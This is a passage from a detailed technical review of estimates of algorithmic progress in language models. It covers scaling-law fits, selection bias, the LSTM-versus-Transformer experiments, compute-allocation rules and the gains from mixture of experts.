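| Steady gains, separate exponents for Transformers | 0.0501 |
| Drifting exponents only | 0.0630 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.0631 |

In an appendix, they conclude that changes in the exponents contributed negligibly. A model in which only the exponents drifted over time predicted hardly better than one with no progress at all, and its fitted rates of drift were only about 0.001 to 0.01. When they allowed both kinds of progress, the steady gains accounted for most of it.

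The test had little power to detect a change of exponent. The two best versions are tied, which is a reason to prefer the simpler one but isn't evidence against drift. The failure of the version with drift alone rules out only the extreme case in which steeper curves account for all progress. Ho and colleagues defined drift to have no effect on a model with the fewest parameters and least training data in their dataset, so drift alone can't explain any progress at that size.

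The tiny drift rates are also hard to interpret because their effect depends on how the year is counted. The drifting exponent is p + r·log Y, where r is the drift rate and Y is the year. If Y is the calendar year, log Y rises by only 0.004 between 2014 and 2023, and r would have to exceed 2 to change the exponent by 0.01. If Y counts years from the start of the data, log Y rises by about 2, and an r of 0.01 adds 0.02 to the exponent, which is half the fitted data exponent.

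The data are also limited in range. About 80 per cent of the models with known compute lie between 4×10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Ho and colleagues say that in much of this range they can hardly distinguish the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues from those of Kaplan and colleagues, even though the two sets differ several-fold. A drift of one or two hundredths in an exponent would be much harder to detect.

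Leaving out the floor makes the exponent appear to shrink as models grow, which could also hide a real increase. Ho and colleagues added a floor as a check and obtained a halving time of 8.8 months. But the fitted floor was about zero on their main benchmark, so the check doesn't test the effect of a realistic floor.

Their estimate for the Transformer has the same limitation. They modeled the Transformer as reducing both terms of the loss by a constant proportion, and found a compute multiplier of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7) at 10^25 FLOP and 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP. The two figures are close because the formula gives the Transformer the same exponents as the networks it replaced.

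A cruder method, which doesn't use the formula, is to plot the compute of successive models that reached a given level of performance. If newer methods had steeper curves, the compute required should fall faster at higher levels of performance. Ho and colleagues found that it halved every 14.9 months for the level of Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher, the strongest of the three. Megatron-LM and GPT-2 performed almost equally well, yet their halving times differ by a factor of 2.5, so the noise is larger than any pattern.

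### When better algorithms and bigger budgets go together

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to a different assumption in the formula, that algorithmic quality depends only on the date. Some developers have better methods than others in the same year, and developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

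If developers with better algorithms also train on more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, and the estimated exponent is too high. The estimated rate of progress is then too low, because it is the yearly improvement divided by the exponent. If developers with better algorithms use less data, for example because they can lead the market without it, the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill considers both plausible. He simulated the effect using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' records and a true rate of 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between hidden algorithmic quality and data was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

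Whitfill roughly estimates the size of the real bias by comparing the data exponent from experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, about 0.37, with the 0.04 from the historical fit. If the experimental value is right, the historical estimate of progress is about nine times too high. In the calculation above, v would fall from 0.90 to about 0.10, so data efficiency would improve by 10 per cent a year instead of growing 2.5-fold.

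This correction is probably too large. The experimental exponent describes the loss above a floor, whereas Ho and colleagues fitted the whole loss. Leaving the floor out of the fit shrinks the yearly improvement and the exponent in roughly the same proportion, so most of the error cancels when one is divided by the other. Replacing only the exponent undoes this cancellation. Whitfill himself says the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

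His argument also applies to steeper curves. A method with a higher exponent has its largest advantage in the largest runs, so hidden quality and scale are correlated even if every developer uses the same method. The fitted effect of compute may then include part of the method's gain.

### One slope for every year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with part of the selection problem by measuring the effect of compute separately. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

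capability = k·log F + b

The slope k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used one training recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

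The range is wide, from 1 to 50, mostly because the three slopes differ. Each slope is estimated from four models. The first two generations have slopes of 0.18 and 0.20, which give central estimates of 5-fold and 4-fold a year. Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which gives an estimate of 20-fold. When the Rosetta Stone paper estimates the slope from all models at once, the rate drops to 2.7-fold a year at the capability frontier, but that slope includes some of the algorithmic progress it should exclude.

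Using one value of k for all years means that progress can only shift the line in parallel. In an appendix, the authors consider what happens if k changes instead. Testing for such a change would mean checking whether the yearly gain in capability is larger at large compute budgets than at small ones, but they judged that they had too little data to try.

Their figures for progress at fixed compute show no visible trend with scale. The gain is 1.6 capability units a year near 10^23 FLOP, about 0.3 near 10^24 and 1.2 near 4×10^26, where there are only three models. Taken literally, the Llama slopes suggest that the newest recipe benefits least from scale, but the researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result and cannot explain it.

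### Better data

A 2026 review by Epoch AI found that published estimates of algorithmic progress, including their error bars, range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It lists Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate as 3-fold, with an interval that widened to 1.5–64 after a data update. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimate 3-fold, with an interval of 2–40, and Scher's median is 16-fold. The review's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2–50.

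A ten-fold gain every year is hard to reconcile with the changes developers have visibly made. DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, so that rate implies a millionfold gain between them. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with different versions of attention and position encoding, but Epoch AI doubts that such changes could produce so large a gain. It proposes two explanations: better data, and improvements that make performance rise faster with compute.

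Epoch AI draws on an argument by Beren Millidge for the second explanation. Early developers trained models on barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter the text heavily, adjust the mixture of sources, pay experts to write examples and use other models to generate more, often aimed at the tasks they want the new model to do well. Companies spend billions of dollars on this, which they would be unlikely to do if it had little effect.

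In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, trained this way, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, an apparent gain of more than thirtyfold. Part of that gain comes from not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also helps the most capable models less, because they have no stronger teacher to learn from.

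The evidence that data explains most of the measured progress is suggestive at best. In Ho and colleagues' 2024 fit, nearly all of the gain appears as more efficient use of data. But the fit can't separate better data from algorithms that learn more from the same data, and Epoch AI notes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes make the gain appear as more efficient use of parameters instead. If distillation accounted for much of the progress, excluding distilled models should lower the estimated rate, but in the Rosetta Stone paper, excluding them raises it from about 5-fold to about 6-fold.

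Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on how performance is measured. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, better data probably improves benchmark results and practical usefulness more than it improves loss on ordinary text. If so, better data explains more of the Rosetta Stone estimate, which is based on benchmarks, than of the earlier 22,000-fold figure, which is based on loss.

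Better data and steeper curves should also affect progress differently when compute grows slowly. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. The two explanations can overlap, because better data might itself make the curve steeper.

### Two histories with the same record

Even perfect measurements of the leading models could not show whether progress came from scale-invariant improvements or from a better scaling exponent. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^20 FLOP in year 0 and budgets then quadruple every year. The initial methods have an exponent of 0.10. In one history, researchers find scale-invariant improvements each year that together halve the compute needed to reach a given loss. In another, everyone switches in year 0 to a method with an exponent of 0.15, which gives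 the same loss as the old one at 10^20 FLOP, and researchers find no further improvements. The table gives the reducible loss as a fraction of its value in year 0.

| Year | Largest budget (FLOP) | Largest model, steady improvements | Largest model, one steeper curve | Model with 10^20 FLOP, steady improvements | Model with 10^20 FLOP, one steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0×10^20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
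| 2 | 1.6×10^21 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.6×10^22 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4.1×10^23 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 6.6×10^24 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The largest models are identical in the two histories, because effective compute grows eightfold a year with steady improvements, and 8^(−0.10) equals 4^(−0.15). An analyst who has data only on these models and assumes an exponent of 0.10 will report that efficiency doubled every year, or rose 256-fold in eight years, whichever history is true.

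The answer depends heavily on the assumed exponent. If the exponent is x, the same record implies yearly progress by a factor of 4^(0.15/x − 1), which is 1 (no progress) when x is 0.15, 2 when x is 0.10 and 16 when x is 0.05. The same sensitivity produces much of the spread in the Rosetta Stone estimates, where k corresponds to x.

These exponents are invented, but realistic ones have a similar effect. With the exponents Gundlach and colleagues measured and budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, a single switch from the LSTM to the Transformer would look like progress of 1.7-fold a year.

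The meaning of "progress" also becomes ambiguous. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares measuring it by how many times more compute old algorithms need to match new models with measuring it by how many times less compute new algorithms need to match old ones. With steady improvements, both measures equal 256 after eight years. With one steeper curve, the old method needs 256 times as much compute as the new one to match the largest model of year 8, but both need the same amount to match the best model of year 0.

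Small models trained with the latest methods would distinguish the histories, as the last two columns of the table show. Many of the recent small models in real records come from developers whose methods lag behind the leaders', which makes progress at small scale look too slow, while others are distilled from larger models, which makes it look too fast.

The well-documented small model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, engineering that makes fuller use of the chips for 2.5, better learning algorithms for 5 and better data for 8. Algorithms and data together would then account for a factor of 40, or 1.7 a year, and algorithms alone for about 1.26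 a year. If these guesses are roughly right, progress at small scale was real but slower than the roughly threefold yearly rate in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. The guesses are the essay's own, and its author did not check them in detail.

Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the algorithm and the compute independently, so they can train old and new methods at the same range of scales and compare the slopes directly. Gundlach and colleagues did this for several past innovations and attribute most of the 22,000-fold gain to two whose benefits depend on scale.

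## Experiments that re-run past innovations at several scales

When one team trains both the old and the new method on the same data and over the same range of scales, differences between developers can't distort the comparison. Researchers ran such experiments as early as 2017, and the first results suggested that a better architecture lowers the loss curve without making it steeper.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained leading networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of their data. Each subset was about twice as large as the one before, and the largest was hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each subset, they searched for the model size and settings that gave the lowest error, using roughly 50 years of processor time. In every field, error fell as a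 power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Within a field, better architectures and optimizers reduced the error but did not change the exponent.

*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared three networks trained to translate English into German on between 500,000 and 512 million sentence pairs. The first was a standard Transformer, with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The second replaced that decoder with an LSTM, a recurrent network, and the third was a decoder-only Transformer like GPT. A single data exponent of about a quarter fitted all three, so a weaker network needed a constant multiple of the data to match a stronger one at any target loss. Filtering the data or adding noise also hardly changed the exponent. The exponent became significantly worse only when a model had generated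 one side of each sentence pair.

These results fit the theories that trace the exponent to the data, but they cover a narrow range of designs. Bansal and colleagues' hybrid kept the Transformer encoder, and they say they don't know whether the finding would hold for very different architectures. Hestness and colleagues compared the LSTM with another recurrent network.

Both teams also measured loss against data, but two networks with the same data exponent can have different compute exponents. Suppose both have a data exponent q of 0.28, so an experiment that varied only the data would show two parallel curves, but the first has a size exponent p of 0.34 and the second 0.20. The frontier formula, α = pq/(p+q), gives compute exponents of 0.154 and 0.117, and the first network's multiplier over the second grows by a factor of about 1.7 with every tenfold increase in compute.

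### Early signs that the LSTM scales differently

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* compares LSTMs and Transformers with equal numbers of parameters, trained on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens. An LSTM must compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can access each earlier token directly. Larger Transformers also improved faster as the passage went on, so this access seems to become more valuable as models grow.

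If an LSTM can't make full use of context, it might have a higher irreducible loss than a Transformer, a lower scaling exponent, or both. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers on recorded speech and found the same irreducible loss for both. Gundlach and colleagues, in their review of this work, report that the Transformer had the steeper curve.

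### Three families of small models

Gundlach and colleagues ran the most direct test in language modelling. They trained three families of models on C4, a large collection of web text, with the same tokenizer and passages of 128 tokens:

- The "modern" Transformer uses components that are now standard.
- The "retro" Transformer reverts four of those components to approximate the original design of 2017.
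- The LSTM follows a strong recipe from before the Transformer and has a single layer.

The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. Every model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual optimum, so that each run would pass its most efficient point. For each family, the lowest loss reached by any run at each compute budget then gives the compute-optimal frontier. By the 6ND rule, the runs used between about 6×10^14 and 2×10^17 FLOP. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 processors, a model introduced in 2017.

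They tuned the learning rate separately for each family to keep the comparison fair. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, in short runs with 5 per cent of the usual data, and fitted a formula for the best learning rate at any size. They then fitted a power law to each frontier, with the irreducible loss fixed at 1.9. When they let this value vary, it stayed close to 1.9 for all three families.

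### Gains that do not multiply

Before comparing slopes, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component, to measure what each innovation contributed. They started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and calculated how much more compute each altered version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss gives the correct token a typical probability of about one in 200.

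| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising (rescaling) the values before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation, instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
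| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | Less than 1.05 |

Some of these gains are smaller than those reported earlier for the same change. Papers that introduced a method generally claimed larger gains from it than later papers that used it as one baseline among several.

The combined gain is also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The retro Transformer reverts everything in the table except the optimizer. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. Including the step from the LSTM, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a network suit one another, so an old component does more harm in a new design than in the one it came from. Adam, for example, helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. Combining the gains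 that individual papers report will therefore exaggerate total progress.

The size of the shortfall is less certain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from the fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

At this scale, the experiments explain very little of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from historical records. Gundlach and colleagues add rough estimates from other papers: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (a model in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

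### A gap that widens with compute

Most of the missing factor could come from the difference between the slopes. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

All three families learned from the same text with the same tokenizer, so the data alone can't explain why the LSTM's curve is shallower. This is evidence against the strictest version of the data-based theories. The two Transformers are less of a problem for those theories, since changing four components barely altered the slope. Transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent also had nearly the same exponent as those trained with AdamW, although their training was less stable, and Gundlach and colleagues found them nearly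 impossible to scale with more than 128 passages per update.

They conclude that each tested component is scale-invariant, which goes slightly too far because they did not measure the slope for every component separately. One that steepens the curve could offset another that flattens it. Also, if the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the modern Transformer's advantage over the retro one grows by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, and roughly doubles between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP.

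The figure of 29 already seems to involve some extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP, but the fitted curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only near 10^18 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues also argue that scale-dependent innovations can look modest in small tests, which would make them hard to recognise without a lot of compute. The Transformer is a poor example of this, because at a loss of 5.3 the retro Transformer was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM, a far larger gain than any component in the table provided. A comparison at that scale would have shown that the Transformer was better, but not how much its advantage would grow.

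### Splitting compute between model size and text

The other scale-dependent innovation on their list is the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and amount of training text to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Their figure for this gain comes from the calculation described earlier using Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, not from an experiment.

Kaplan's rule, converted to the same units, makes the number of parameters N grow as C^0.73 and the number of tokens D as C^0.27. In the formula, the penalty for a finite model falls as N^(−0.34) and the penalty for finite data as D^(−0.28). Under Kaplan's rule,

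- the model penalty falls as C^(−0.73 × 0.34) = C^(−0.248), and
- the data penalty falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.28) = C^(−0.076).

Under the best split, the model and data penalties both fall as C^(−0.154). Kaplan's rule therefore reduces the model penalty faster than necessary and the data penalty much too slowly. The table shows both penalties, calculated from the published constants.

| Compute (FLOP) | Model penalty, Kaplan's rule | Data penalty, Kaplan's rule | Sum | Lowest possible sum | Compute multiplier |
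|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.07 | 1.26 | 4.33 | 3.74 | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 18 |

At 10^16 FLOP, Kaplan's rule makes the model too small, and the model penalty dominates. That penalty falls quickly as compute grows, so the rule matches the best split near 10^19 FLOP. Beyond that point, it makes models too large for their data. At 10^22 FLOP, the rule gives about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, whereas the formula's optimum is 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens.

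Once the data penalty accounts for almost all of the loss above the floor, the loss under Kaplan's rule behaves like a single power law with an exponent of 0.076. The multiplier formula then gives a multiplier that grows as C^(1 − 0.076/0.154), or about C^0.51, so the lasting difference looks like a change of exponent.

Someone who tested the two rules between 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP would see the benefit of the better split shrink to nothing, and extrapolating that trend would point in the wrong direction. (A later section covers why Kaplan's team arrived at its rule.)

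### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues next extend their curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the budget they use for 2023, and multiply three factors:

- 352 for replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule
- 3.7 for replacing Kaplan's rule with the better split
- 2.6 for all the scale-invariant innovations

The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, where two successive doublings count equally, the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the gain and the better split for 16 per cent, so 88 per cent comes from scale-dependent innovations. Ho and colleagues, who gave the Transformer the same exponents as older networks, credited it with about 20 per cent of all progress.

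The factors of 352 and 3.7 don't seem to be independent, because the retro Transformer in the experiments already used the better split. Extending its fitted curve and the LSTM's to this budget gives a gap of roughly 1,400, close to the product of 352 and 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues therefore appear to have divided the measured gap between the two innovations. If so, an error in the calculation for Kaplan's rule would shift credit from one innovation to the other without changing the total. The factor of 2.6 is close to the product of the 1.33 measured for modern components and the 2 assumed for mixture of experts. Later measurements, covered in the next section, suggest that the gain from mixture of experts also grows with scale.

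The total of 3,360 is smaller than 22,000 by an unexplained factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents, or many small innovations that they didn't examine. The total omits their rough factors of 3 for datasets and 1.6 for tokenizers, which together would cover most of the gap.

But the remainder also depends on the chosen compute budget. Chinchilla was trained with about 45 times as much compute a year earlier. Because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows, the same fitted curves would give the full 22,000-fold gain at about 4×10^24 FLOP, with no additional innovations. The experiments show that a gain of this order is plausible for large models, but they can't establish how much of it remains to be explained.

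The implied progress is much slower for small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law, the long-run trend of cheaper and denser chips.

These figures come from a revised version of the paper, and many discussions still use earlier ones. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published with ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a total of 6,930 rather than 3,360, with close to 90 per cent of the logarithmic gain from scale-dependent innovations. Forethought cites a total of 21,400 for 2017 to 2025, which includes growth in compute after 2023, and advantages over the LSTM of 6 and 28 rather than 7.9 and 29. From these earlier figures, Forethought reports that holding compute at 10^18 FLOP reduces the 21,400-fold gain to 155-fold and lengthens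 the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. It also reports that the switch from LSTM to Transformer still provides nearly all of that slower progress.

### Progress depends on the baseline

Scale-dependent innovations also make it unclear what a rate of algorithmic progress means. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger version of the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without changing the method. They assume that mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale.

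The developer's compute multiplier relative to the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind each time the budget rises. After five years the multiplier is more than 11 times its starting value. For the same models, the multiplier relative to dense Transformers, in which every token uses the whole network, stays at 2 from the first year to the fifth, so the rate of progress by this measure is zero.

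If every innovation were scale-invariant, every baseline would give the same growth rate. Each old method would need a fixed multiple of the new method's compute to match its performance, and that multiple would cancel out when the analyst compared one year with another.

A forecaster therefore has to name the baseline. A prediction that efficiency relative to the LSTM will keep growing by 63 per cent a year could be correct even if developers find no better method during that period.

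### How reliable is the LSTM's slope?

The total depends mainly on the LSTM's scaling exponent and on extrapolating it far beyond the experiments. By that extrapolation, an LSTM would need about 1.7×10^25 FLOP to match the retro Transformer at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which is more than a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments. Nobody is known to have trained a language-modelling LSTM at close to that scale, so the figure has not been checked directly.

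Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain changes if the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger. When they kept the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured and changed only the slope from there, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and kept the coefficient of the power law fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is the better guide because, with the coefficient fixed, changing the exponent also moves the LSTM's predicted reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP by a fifth or more, which contradicts the measurements. In both cases the two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain. The drop in the total from 6,930 to 3,360 between versions of the paper is small compared with either range.

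The fitted LSTM exponent has a statistical error of only about 0.001, but poor tuning could cause a larger error. If better settings reduced the loss of the largest LSTM by 0.1 and left the smallest unchanged, the exponent would rise from 0.067 to about 0.074, which would remove roughly a quarter of the gap. A tuning error of that size is plausible, because when Gundlach and colleagues tested an LSTM with and without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, the loss differed by 0.6.

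They accept that more tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling, and say that researchers needed years to find good settings for the Transformer. Their Transformer exponent has some independent support, since it is close to the range of 0.092 to 0.106 from another study that used the same tokenizer and similar data. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so the LSTM curve has no comparable check.

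Having only one layer at every size may also have handicapped the LSTM, since the Transformers gained layers as they grew wider. But when Gundlach and colleagues repeated the experiment with two-layer LSTMs, the results were worse at every scale they tested, with a lower exponent. Earlier studies also favour one layer for small LSTMs, though more layers could work better in models thousands of times larger.

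The LSTMs are also unusually small. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the table that converts between tokens and numbers has 19.3 million parameters. That is about 94 per cent of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million, compared with about 44 per cent in the largest Transformer. Only 1.2 million of the LSTM's parameters are in the recurrent part. Making the LSTM bigger therefore mostly meant making its table bigger, and the measured slope may not apply to larger LSTMs, in which the recurrent part would have most of the parameters.

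The treatment of context could bias the result in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues adopted a training recipe that traces the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, which makes longer connections harder to learn. But a Transformer's main advantage is its use of distant tokens, and passages of 128 tokens give it little opportunity to use them, so it might have gained more with longer passages.

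*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) used two-layer Transformers that read only 100 tokens at a time to reproduce several essential results about language-model scaling. This is some evidence that very small models are useful for studying how Transformers scale, but it doesn't provide similar evidence for LSTMs.

An incorrect floor is a smaller concern. Gundlach and colleagues refitted the curves with irreducible losses between 1.6 and 2.2, and the total changed much less than it did when they varied the exponent gap. But this test used the same floor for all the models. The lowest loss in the comparison was 4.4, far above any plausible floor, so a difference between the two architectures' floors would be hard to detect. If the LSTM has a higher floor because it uses context less well, its disadvantage at large scale would be greater than the exponents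 imply.

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data, because loss on one dataset is hard to compare with loss on another. They note from the literature that most historical web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, while the creators of DCLM, a newer dataset, claim a tenfold gain. They also acknowledge that better data might raise the exponent. Their 88 per cent share therefore describes the gains they could account for, mostly from architecture and the division of compute. It could rise or fall if someone ran the same kind of experiment on old and new training data.

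## Tests of newer architectures, optimizers and data methods

Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a scale-invariant innovation that reduces compute by a factor of 2. Researchers who trained such models at several scales report larger savings that increase with compute. Other teams have tested the Muon optimizer and networks that gain layers during training. All of these can be compared with the Transformer, whose multiplier over the LSTM grows by about 90 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute, according to the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

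### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a standard Transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces this network with many such networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. With 64 full-size experts and one used per token, the layer stores 64 times as many feed-forward parameters, but the arithmetic per token hardly changes.

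Developers can also cut the experts into smaller pieces. If they split each of the 64 experts in two and send every token to two pieces, the amount of arithmetic stays the same, but the router can choose among 8,128 pairs instead of 64 single experts. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) call the number of pieces per expert the granularity. They trained more than 100 models with a 64-fold expansion and a granularity between 1 and 16, along with dense models for comparison, and fitted a loss formula to each kind. According to their formulas, a mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense Transformer trained with 20 times as much compute, and this factor exceeds 40 above 10^25 FLOP.

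Both figures are extrapolations. By the 6ND rule, the largest runs used about 2×10^19 FLOP, so even the factor of 20 requires extending the dense curve a hundredfold beyond the data. The small runs also used more data per parameter than the large ones they are meant to predict. Every model trained on at least 190 tokens per active parameter (a parameter that a given token uses), while the best mixture of experts at 2×10^20 FLOP would, by the fitted formula, train on about 29. All runs used the same peak learning rate. The fitted loss floor is only 0.47, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.37 at 5×10^25 FLOP. That is well below the floor of 1.9 that Gundlach and colleagues found for the same collection of web text, though they used shorter passages.

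Most of the predicted gain is a constant factor. The fitted size and data exponents are 0.126 and 0.127 for dense models, and 0.115 and 0.147 for mixtures of experts. The frontier formula gives almost equal compute exponents, 0.063 for dense models and 0.065 for mixtures of experts. This difference alone would make the multiplier grow by about 5 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. Larger budgets also make finer experts worthwhile, which adds slightly to this growth.

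A rise from 20 to 40 between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP would mean growth of 15 per cent per tenfold increase in compute. Recalculating from Krajewski and colleagues' published constants gives about 19 at 2×10^20 FLOP and 28 at 5×10^25, or 7 per cent per tenfold increase. Rounding could explain most of the discrepancy, which means the growth rate depends on the fourth decimal place of the exponents. The exponents are nearly equal, which fits Liu and Gore's expectation that experts change only the coefficients. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study, likewise describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes constants.

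Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group, provide better-tested evidence in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first searched for the best learning rate and batch size between 3×10^17 and 3×10^20 FLOP, separately for dense models and mixtures of experts, and then measured how the multiplier depends on the design. The multiplier rises as a power of compute, and it also rises as the share of experts in use falls. They predicted a multiplier of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses 3.1 per cent of its experts.

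Tian and colleagues checked the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens, a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower final loss using about 5×10^21 FLOP, compared with about 3.7×10^22 for the dense model. This is a direct comparison at a substantial scale, with no extrapolated baseline. However, by their own rules for dividing compute between model size and data, both models were too small for their budgets and trained on too much text, so the result shows the gain in long training runs and not on the compute-optimal frontier. A single test at one scale also can't confirm how fast the gain grows.

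Several differences could explain why one team reports 20 and the other 7:

- **Sparsity.** Krajewski and colleagues' models use one sixty-fourth of their expert parameters for each token, about half the share in the tested model of Tian and colleagues. Sparser models have higher multipliers.
- **Tuning.** At 10^19 FLOP, Tian and colleagues' rule recommends a learning rate of about 0.0014 for a mixture of experts, with a batch size close to the one Krajewski and colleagues used. Krajewski and colleagues trained every model at 0.0002. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the values may not transfer directly, but a poorly tuned dense baseline would inflate the multiplier.
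- **Granularity.** In Krajewski and colleagues' formula, the best granularity rises from 8 to 64 as budgets grow, and this contributes to the widening gap. Tian and colleagues find a best value that doesn't depend on compute, equivalent to 16 to 24 in the other team's units.

The flat factor of 2 probably describes older, less sparse designs. Tian and colleagues mention DeepSeekMoE, which uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token and performs about as well as a dense model that uses 2.5 times as many, 7 billion.

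An earlier study by Aidan Clark and colleagues (2022) found the opposite trend, concluding that dense models would overtake mixtures of experts as both grew larger. The study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the result to this choice, because it would leave very large models short of data. Their explanation is plausible, but the constants in their own formulas don't support it. With those constants, the penalty for finite data is lower for the mixture of experts whenever the training set exceeds about 1,300 tokens, so dense models trained on 130 billion tokens would never overtake mixtures of experts. Another factor, such as the method of routing tokens, may have contributed.

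If the true multiplier is about 7 instead of 2, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the total gain rises from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold, and the unexplained part of the historical 22,000-fold gain shrinks from a factor of 6.5 to less than 2. A multiplier of 20 would raise the total to about 34,000-fold, which exceeds the historical gain. These corrections apply only if the models in the historical record used designs this sparse.

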